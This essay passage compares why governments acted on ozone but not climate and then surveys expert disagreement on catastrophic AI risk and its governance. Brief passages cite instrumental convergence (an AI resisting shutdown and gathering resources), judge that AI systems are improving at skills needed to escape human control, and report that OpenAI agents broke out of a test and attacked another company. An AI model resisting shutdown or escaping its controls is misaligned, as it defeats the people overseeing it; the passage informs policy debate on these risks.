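Scientific consensus has had the most effect where a legislature decided in advance what should follow from it. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate vehicle pollution that it judges dangerous, and Britain's Climate Change Act requires ministers to take scientific knowledge into account when they set carbon limits. Sarewitz recommended a similar order, with the political choice first and the science second. This works only as long as the political choice stands, and in both countries one of the main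 parties has since turned against that choice.

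## Why did governments act sooner on ozone, with less agreement?

Sweden could tax carbon on its own, but a treaty requires many governments to agree. Governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether human activity had begun to damage it.

Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once put in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they aren't flammable or toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine breaks down ozone without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

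### A treaty ahead of the proof

Nobody had yet observed ozone loss caused by CFCs, and an executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". Americans still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nonessential sprays.

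The scientific case then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered that to between 2% and 4%. Members of the American delegation to the international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

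In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising research and cooperation but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. This "hole" alarmed the public, but scientists disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in the winds or in the sun's activity.

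The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. During the final talks, aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole to measure chlorine compounds, and the research team announced its first results only after the signing. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone was also declining elsewhere. The US Senate had approved the treaty unanimously the day before. Sunstein lists the panel among the influences on the Montreal talks, but it reported six months after they ended.

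The ozone negotiators had a 1986 assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would cause large losses of ozone. They had an agreed forecast, but there was still no agreement on what had caused the damage already observed. Governments were in roughly the same position on climate after the IPCC's 1990 report. Uncertainty about the cause of observed changes therefore can't by itself explain why the 1992 climate convention had no binding limits.

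Stronger evidence did later help to tighten the ozone treaty. Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000. By the time Sunstein wrote, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

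### Experts inside the government

One explanation for the treaty is that the scientists were unusually well connected. In *Introduction* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. He argues in a companion article, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), that such a network gathered information on ozone, took it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced when and how strictly they limited CFCs.

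UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators, as a member of the network alongside Molina, Rowland and other researchers. The scientists therefore had a close link to government and didn't have to win him over from outside.

This helps explain how the findings reached officials so quickly, but less well why governments acted on them. Climate scientists also had a network by the late 1980s, including those who met at Villach and later wrote the IPCC's reports. British Antarctic researchers discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government resisted deep cuts. In Washington, EPA wanted strict limits, but the White House budget office didn't. According to a senior participant whom Sunstein quotes, a major break in the dispute came when the president's economic advisers found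 that the benefits of limits far outweighed the costs. That finding relied on scientists' forecasts of skin cancer, so expert knowledge still mattered, but it was most persuasive once economists had estimated the harm in money.

### The national balance sheet

Sunstein thinks the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because officials thought only Montreal was a bargain. The table gives his figures for each treaty's expected benefits and costs to the United States, in billions of dollars at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

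| Policy | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's limits, US alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's limits, US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The EPA projected that without controls the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, causing over five million American deaths from skin cancer and 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce the deaths to about 200,000 and the cataract cases to two million. The agency put a money value on the harm avoided, using a low discount rate so that benefits in the distant future still counted for a lot. If the United States acted alone, the ozone layer would still shrink by 49% by 2100, but by only 10.4% by 2050. Delaying the loss was valuable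 enough to justify acting alone.

For Kyoto, Sunstein relied on *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They estimated that complying would cost the United States $852 billion if countries could not trade emission permits, and $91 billion if every country could. The $325 billion in the table assumes trading among industrialised countries, the case they thought most likely. The benefit was small because Kyoto would lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C, and because they expected moderate warming to do little economic damage in the United States. The zero in the last row reflects Sunstein's own assumption that American cuts alone would not significantly reduce the harm to the United States.

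EPA estimated the treaty's benefits at about 170 times its cost, so they would have exceeded the cost even if EPA had overstated them a hundredfold.

The Kyoto result depends more on the assumptions, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because Nordhaus and Boyer discounted the future more steeply than EPA did. Moving from Nordhaus's discount rate to Stern's makes damage a century away worth about twelve times as much today. As a crude check, multiplying the American benefit by 12 gives $144 billion, still less than half the cost. The same adjustment raises the global benefit from $96 billion to more than $1.1 trillion, against a cost of at least $217 billion. With a low discount rate, then, Kyoto looks worthwhile for the world as a whole but not for the United States.

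Sunstein admits that few senators would have known these figures, and claims only that they had a rough sense of them. But lobbyists had helped shape it. An early analysis by the Clinton administration put the added energy costs at $70 to $110 a year for an average family, while an industry-funded study estimated a cost of $2,700 a year per household. Sunstein considers the higher figure wildly inflated, but it received wide publicity. Perceived national cost and industry pressure therefore partly overlap as explanations.

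The estimates also cover only Kyoto, and a broader treaty might have prevented far more damage per dollar. Orszag and Dinan (2008), then at the Congressional Budget Office, agreed that a worldwide system of incentives would lower the total cost of cutting emissions, but doubted that it would much change who benefited. If the worst damage falls on other countries, Americans still have less reason to pay for a treaty, even a cheaper one.

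Countries that changed sides between ozone and climate are good evidence for Sunstein's view. On ozone, the United States pushed for 95% cuts while Britain, a major exporter of CFCs, wanted to wait and learn more. On climate, Britain favoured binding limits and the United States resisted them. Britain's Kyoto target was also easier to meet than it looked, because its emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level when the treaty was agreed. Germany's were 10% below, largely because East German industry had collapsed. Britain and the United States switched sides because the costs had changed, not because their ministers had come to trust scientists more or less.

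### A product that DuPont could replace

A few chemical companies faced most of the cost of giving up CFCs, while the benefits were spread over everyone. Laws that divide costs and benefits this way often fail, and the companies did fight regulation for a decade. But in 1986 DuPont called for an international freeze on CFC emissions and for broad participation in any agreement to phase them out.

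DuPont's reasons for supporting an international limit on CFCs are still unclear. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and being blamed for skin cancer was bad for its reputation. It also expected to do well from selling substitutes. American companies had already lost most of the aerosol market at home, so they had less to lose from an international limit than their European rivals. Some European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create customers for them.

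The political scientist Robert Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that ozone depletion was suited to a technological solution, which gave the companies that controlled the technology a central role. He thinks the usual story that governments set limits and companies then adapt is only partly true. DuPont's behaviour supports both parts of this argument. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed when rules seemed likely again. Governments could agree to limits more easily because substitutes were possible, and companies developed substitutes faster because they expected limits.

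Most fossil fuel companies have no comparable substitute to sell. DuPont could sell a different coolant to the same refrigerator makers, but a coal company has no special advantage in making solar panels, and its mine is worthless without buyers for coal. Addressing climate change also requires far more change than protecting the ozone layer did. Magraw (2008), who headed the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change and how many more measures it requires. A different coolant hardly affects a refrigerator's owner, while replacing fossil fuels means changing power stations, cars, heating, steelworks and farms.

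### Making it costly to stay out

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's design. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members, so each country that joined gave the others another reason to join. A country would have lost little by staying out if few others had joined, but once the largest economies were members, it could lose both its supply of CFCs and its export market for refrigerators.

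The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving CFC production to countries outside the treaty, a shift DuPont had warned about. Developing countries received ten more years before their cuts began and, later, money to help pay for substitutes. Kyoto also required less of developing countries, but it had no trade penalty for countries that refused to join or missed their targets.

Barrett's account explains very well why nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. It explains less about why the United States wanted a strict treaty in the first place, since trade restrictions have little force until some large markets have joined. Trade restrictions would also be harder to use for climate. An inspector can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but almost every product takes energy to make, and the carbon emitted in making it leaves no trace in the product. The European Union has nevertheless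 begun to apply a carbon charge to some imports, such as steel and cement.

### Is climate policy weak because countries free-ride?

Barrett's penalties are meant to prevent free-riding, in which a country enjoys the benefits of other countries' efforts without sharing the cost. Many economists consider free-riding the main obstacle to climate policy. For example, suppose two identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a country $6 billion and prevents $4 billion of damage at home and $4 billion in the other country. The table shows each country's net gain or loss, in billions of dollars.

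| | B cuts | B doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A +2, B +2 | A −2, B +4 |
| **A doesn't cut** | A +4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B cuts, A gains $4 billion by not cutting and only $2 billion by cutting too. If B doesn't cut, A breaks even by not cutting and loses $2 billion by cutting. So A is better off not cutting whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Neither cuts, although each would be $2 billion better off if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With almost 200 countries, each one keeps an even smaller share of the benefit from its own cuts.

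If cutting cost only $1 billion, each country would gain $3 billion by acting alone and there would be no dilemma. On ozone, the United States would have gained by acting alone, according to EPA's figures. Kyoto doesn't fit the dilemma either, because on Sunstein's figures the United States would have lost money even if every other country had complied.

American politicians talked as though they feared free riders. The Senate and President George W. Bush both objected to Kyoto partly because it exempted developing countries. But the Montreal Protocol had also treated developing countries more leniently, and no senator voted against it. This suggests that senators minded other countries' exemptions less when the cost to the United States was small. They did have more reason to worry about Kyoto, because China's and India's emissions were growing quickly, whereas poor countries used few CFCs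 in 1987.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) reviewed data, archives and interviews with officials and found little evidence that free-riding drives climate policy. If it did, they reasoned, each government's efforts would depend on what other countries did, and governments would do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. They found that governments adopted climate policies whatever others did, and with or without such a treaty. Sweden taxed carbon before there was any climate treaty, and when Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed. Aklin and Mildenberger think that fights within each country between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose explain climate policy better than free-riding does.

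Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that these tests prove nothing, because the standard theory makes neither prediction. They have a point. In the example above, A won't cut whether or not B does, so the theory doesn't predict that A will copy B. It also predicts too little action, but not necessarily none, because a government that cares only about its own people will still make any cut that costs less than the damage it prevents at home. *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, a rejoinder by Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), answers that supporters of the theory still haven't produced evidence for it.

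A better test needs a prediction that the theory really does make. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, derived one from population size. In their model, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same small amount of harm to every person on Earth. A government that cares only about its own citizens adds up the harm to them and sets its carbon price at that amount:

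carbon price = population × harm per person from one more tonne

If the harm per person is the same everywhere, a government that counts only harm to its own people should set a carbon price proportional to its population. If a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage worldwide, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, should charge about $4, and Sweden about 13 cents. A government that counts harm to everyone should charge the full $100, whatever its population.

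If free-riding explained carbon prices, the United States would have a price about 33 times as high as Sweden's, because it has about 33 times as many people. In 2020 the average price across all emissions was $0.73 a tonne in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden, the reverse of the predicted order. Schmidt and colleagues looked at 195 countries and found no sign that larger ones had higher prices. They also found none among the 40 countries with a carbon price, even after allowing for income, quality of government, use of fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

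Carbon prices leave out subsidies and regulations, which make up much of American climate policy, so the $0.73 figure understates what the United States did. Countries also differ in ways that no list of controls fully captures. Still, the theory predicts differences large enough that some trace of them should have appeared. If a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage, the American price was also lower than even a purely selfish government would have chosen, which free-riding can't explain.

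Schmidt and colleagues also cite a survey of experts involved in the IPCC and the UN climate talks. The experts rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy. They rated free-riding as very important less often than most of the other obstacles on the list.

Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, look for evidence that other countries respond to American pledges. They calculate that the rest of the world has pledged to cut between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of emissions for each tonne the United States has pledged to cut, and suggest that American policy can lead to cuts abroad. But the rest of the world emits about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the United States, so a ratio in that range would be unsurprising even if countries ignored each other's pledges. They also note that pledges are not the same as reductions.

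Free-riding probably helps explain why most governments do less than would be best for the world, and why they write treaties without penalties. Domestic politics explains better than free-riding why some countries do so much more than others.

### Paying now for benefits later

Another common explanation for delay is that climate policy costs money now and mostly helps people decades later, after the politicians who passed it have retired. Voters seem to give little credit for prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

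But the benefits of saving the ozone layer were also distant. EPA counted deaths up to 2165 and projected that most of the ozone loss would come after 2050. The main difference was cost. Divided by the population at the time, the estimated total cost of the Montreal Protocol was less than $90 per American, compared with about $1,200 for Kyoto. Voters and politicians may accept a small cost for a distant benefit but refuse a large cost, so a long delay matters most when the policy is expensive.

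Ozone loss may also have seemed a more immediate threat than it was. People could picture a hole in the sky, and skin cancer was a familiar danger of sunbathing. Sunstein believes this vividness helped, and the public reaction to the hole suggests he is right, but nobody knows how strong the treaty would have been without it.

Voters' unwillingness to pay is harder to measure, because what people say in a survey may not match what they would do. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre et al., 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, while people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. In the United States, 48% said they would give. The Washington State votes on carbon charges suggest that fewer would actually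 pay.

Americans who stopped buying aerosols could use a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray instead, so they gave up almost nothing. The ozone case therefore doesn't show that people will pay more when they trust the science. Reluctance to pay also varies by country, as Sweden's long-standing carbon tax shows. High costs limit what elected governments can ask of voters, but the limit depends on who pays, how visibly, and what they get in return.

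### A climate treaty that resembled Montreal

Ozone and climate differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences mattered. A later agreement on greenhouse gases provides some evidence. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. Manufacturers had newer coolants to sell and lobbied for the amendment, which also restricts HFC trade with countries that don't join.

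The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, a month after every Republican in Congress had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act. Both measures addressed global warming and had the same scientific consensus behind them, but the amendment was cheaper and the main companies affected wanted it.

Kigali had most of Montreal's advantages at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The original two cases also can't show whether any single condition was necessary, or whether trade penalties could make a climate treaty succeed if it remained expensive. The table lists the conditions that favoured the ozone treaty and that climate policy has mostly lacked, with the strength of the evidence for each.

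| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost compared with the national benefit | Estimated US benefit about 170 times the cost | Estimated US cost of Kyoto about 27 times the benefit | Strong: Britain and the United States changed sides as their costs changed |
| Replacements that the same companies could sell | New coolants from DuPont and its rivals | Few for owners of coal and oil | Strong: manufacturers also backed the Kigali Amendment |
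| Few producers and few uses | A small part of the chemical industry | Most of the economy | Moderate: hard to separate from low cost |
| Trade penalties for non-members | In the treaty from the start | None in Kyoto or Paris | Moderate: explains wide membership better than the first agreement |
| Harm that people could easily picture | Skin cancer and a hole over Antarctica | Gradual and varied | Weak: nobody has separated it from the other conditions |

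## Do experts agree about AI risk, and would agreement be enough?

Governments limited CFCs based on a forecast that most experts shared, but AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. Even those who think it could happen disagree about how likely it is.

### What the surveys found

The longest record of AI researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a small research group that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group kept almost all the questions the same in the first three rounds, so the answers from those rounds are comparable.

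*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey round, which drew 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. In one question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

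The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% may reflect only a modest shift in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The mean rose by only two points. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders have no consensus to defer to.

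Nine in ten people invited in 2024 didn't reply, and researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. The journal version of the 2023 paper found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which rules out some kinds of bias but doesn't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers.

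The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2024 researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. In 2023 some researchers were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the figure for extinction or disempowerment from any AI-related cause, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

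### Estimates of different things

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the median expert in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38%.

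Company staff have given higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, publicly agreed with him. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from other researchers, and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* gives one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

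| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or similar loss of power | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | This century | 0.38% |
| Panel of 272 experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other harms | By 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
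| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if nobody regulates or slows AI | Three years | 70% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

These figures mostly describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be misleading. The panel's threshold is also fairly low. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but few people would compare it to human extinction.

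Researchers who speak out about AI risk are not a random sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the big AI companies and admits that they are unrepresentative, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

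Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, but their answers don't provide independent evidence because their training data probably included the survey.

### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?* (2025) and found two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that a capable AI with almost any goal would tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, because both would help it reach that goal. The least worried experts knew least about such arguments. The arguments may be persuasive, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Despite the split between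 camps, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Ignorance can't fully explain the disagreement about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had 22 people debate the risk at length. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved much. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and should change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. They agreed far more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over that period, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such harm.

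Forecasters may also assume different policies. As one of Hanania's readers points out, some optimists presumably expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. Their low estimates of the risk are therefore not a reason to leave AI unrestricted.

### Can anyone put a number on it?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. In a 2024 essay, they considered three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers count past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction. Engineers can calculate when a bridge will fail, but no accepted theory links an AI system's abilities to human extinction. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events this rare. They argue that a government needs a stronger justification than this to restrict people's freedom.

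In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and factories to take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity, even if laboratories improve it quickly. They think this delay gives people time to keep control by familiar means such as audits, access limits and fail-safes. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and attacks than limit who may build powerful systems.

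Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes other sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody could disprove the doom predictions. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could make a deadly virus just by designing one, since a small mistake in the sequence, temperature or timing ruins the result.

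These objections apply to AI forecasts much more than to the attribution of global warming. Climate scientists were explaining a rise in temperature that thermometers had already recorded, so they could check their models against measurements. An AI catastrophe has not happened, and the systems that might cause one don't exist yet. The IPCC's 1990 warning is a closer comparison because it was also a forecast, but physicists had understood for more than a century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

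Still, a government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is in effect judging that the risk is close to zero. It also doesn't need an exact figure to act. Another of Hanania's readers argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy. That seems right for precautions that sacrifice little, but it is harder to accept for a long halt to AI development, which could delay medical cures and would look far more reasonable at 17% than at 0.1%.

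### What rival researchers agree on

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies and leading academics signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The statement is one sentence long and says that reducing that risk should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not have to agree on how large the risk was or what to do about it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) goes into much more detail. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI systems taking over AI research and compressing years of progress into months or less.

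Much depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version, r is the number of times that software becomes twice as efficient when the total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same computer chips run more AI researchers. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work as the last one, but the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2 to the power r. The time needed therefore changes like this:

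time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1 − r)

If r is 0.8, progress slows, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the one before. If r is 1, the pace stays the same. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, at which each doubling takes 13% to 46% less time than the last. They calculate that progress would then become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it down.

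If the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, and AI companies hold most of the data that would settle it. Measurements could resolve this dispute, unlike the one over the probability of extinction, for which Chan and colleagues give no figure.

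Even so, they agree that governments should first require companies to report how much of their research AI now does. They also want tools for slowing that research if necessary, and emergency plans. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the paper, which is impressive. But its authors chose to write together, and neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is among them, so the paper can't show what the whole field thinks.

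Governments have sponsored broader assessments, including *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio also led. More than 100 experts reviewed the evidence for the report and judged in February that current systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way but were improving at some of the skills needed to do so. They also judged that experts disagreed widely about the danger. Five months later, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another company.

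The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members must give governments a summary report every year and, like the IPCC, are not supposed to prescribe policy. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel therefore started without US support, whereas one of the IPCC's main political strengths is that reluctant governments approve its findings.

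### An IPCC for AI?

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that many institutions produce evidence about AI, and that Bengio's reports summarise it well, but that nobody is responsible for getting experts to agree on what it means. He wants researchers to build that agreement themselves through NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. NeurIPS could start with a standing working group, a track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates with surveys before and after.

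He suggests two fairly modest topics: which safety tests are reliable enough for a law to require, and how lawmakers should decide which AI models to regulate. President Biden's 2023 order covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but researchers disagree about whether the amount of computation is a good measure of danger.

Some researchers will say a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that his topics need technical expertise more than political opinions. Others will say the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too, and that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on how to measure it.

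Bommasani's second answer is better than his first. Climate scientists converged partly because the planet kept warming as they had predicted, and debate alone will not produce evidence like that about AI risk. Industry influence is another difficulty, since NeurIPS depends on AI companies for much of its funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this. He also concedes that a search for consensus tends to leave out extreme outcomes. AI experts disagree most about those outcomes, and the IPCC had trouble with them when it assessed ice sheets.

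Speed may be the biggest problem. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce an assessment. AI Impacts took 21 months just to publish a survey, and over roughly that period AI systems went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to more than 80%, by the company's own count. A process this slow would suit questions whose answers change slowly, such as what makes a safety test reliable, much better than questions about what the newest systems can do.

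### Is climate change the right comparison?

Some scholars look to climate policy for guidance on AI, including the law professors Wiener and Rowell in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025). In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener argued that people neglect rare catastrophes because they have no recent experience of them, and that waiting to learn from the first one may be fatal.

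Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more proof, and Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI companies could do the same. They therefore want the first AI laws to make companies disclose the information researchers need. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argues that other movements should avoid becoming as partisan as environmentalism did.

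Others think the comparison with climate change is misleading, for opposite reasons. Sceptics such as Khlaaf think it gives an untested prediction the authority of a well-tested science. Those who fear the worst think climate change is too mild an example. Warming can overshoot 1.5°C and perhaps come back down, whereas the danger Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described to Scripps News is "literally everyone on the planet dying". An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) compares a slowdown with Cold War nuclear arms treaties and thinks it could be even harder to negotiate.

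All of them make reasonable points about the science and the stakes, but costs, institutions and party politics were the main reasons agreement on climate science did not produce timely policy. AI policy has to pass through many of the same institutions.

### Who would pay for restraint?

Suppose experts did agree that AI posed a serious risk of catastrophe. A limit on the most advanced systems would fall mainly on a handful of AI companies, their investors and the firms that sell them chips. By Mancur Olson's logic, they would fight it, and they have plenty of money to do so. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are investing a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

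Data centres differ from coal mines in ways that would make a ban on training more powerful AI models easier to accept. A mine is worthless if nobody may burn coal, but a data centre could keep running existing models under such a ban. Its chips will be out of date within several years anyway, while a coal plant can run for forty. Data centres also employ few people once built, so no town depends on them as Bełchatów depends on coal. Investors would still lose a great deal, because they paid for AI companies expecting them to build much better systems.

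The public would also lose something from a pause. If advanced AI would speed up the search for cures, a pause would harm patients, who would never learn what they had missed. This harm is as hard to see as the benefits of a carbon limit, so patients are unlikely to organise against a pause, but companies can argue on their behalf.

The clearest contrast with the oil industry of the 1990s is that people inside AI companies have publicly asked for restraint. More than 1,250 researchers and executives signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that the world "may need the option to buy time", according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. They asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

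This is encouraging, but such statements are easy to make. Some large companies joined a coalition for carbon limits before 2010 and stopped lobbying once a law no longer seemed likely. Rules that bind everyone may also suit the companies that are already ahead. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation, since each could stop on its own. DuPont backed limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacement, but AI companies have no safer product that would earn them as much.

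### The race with China

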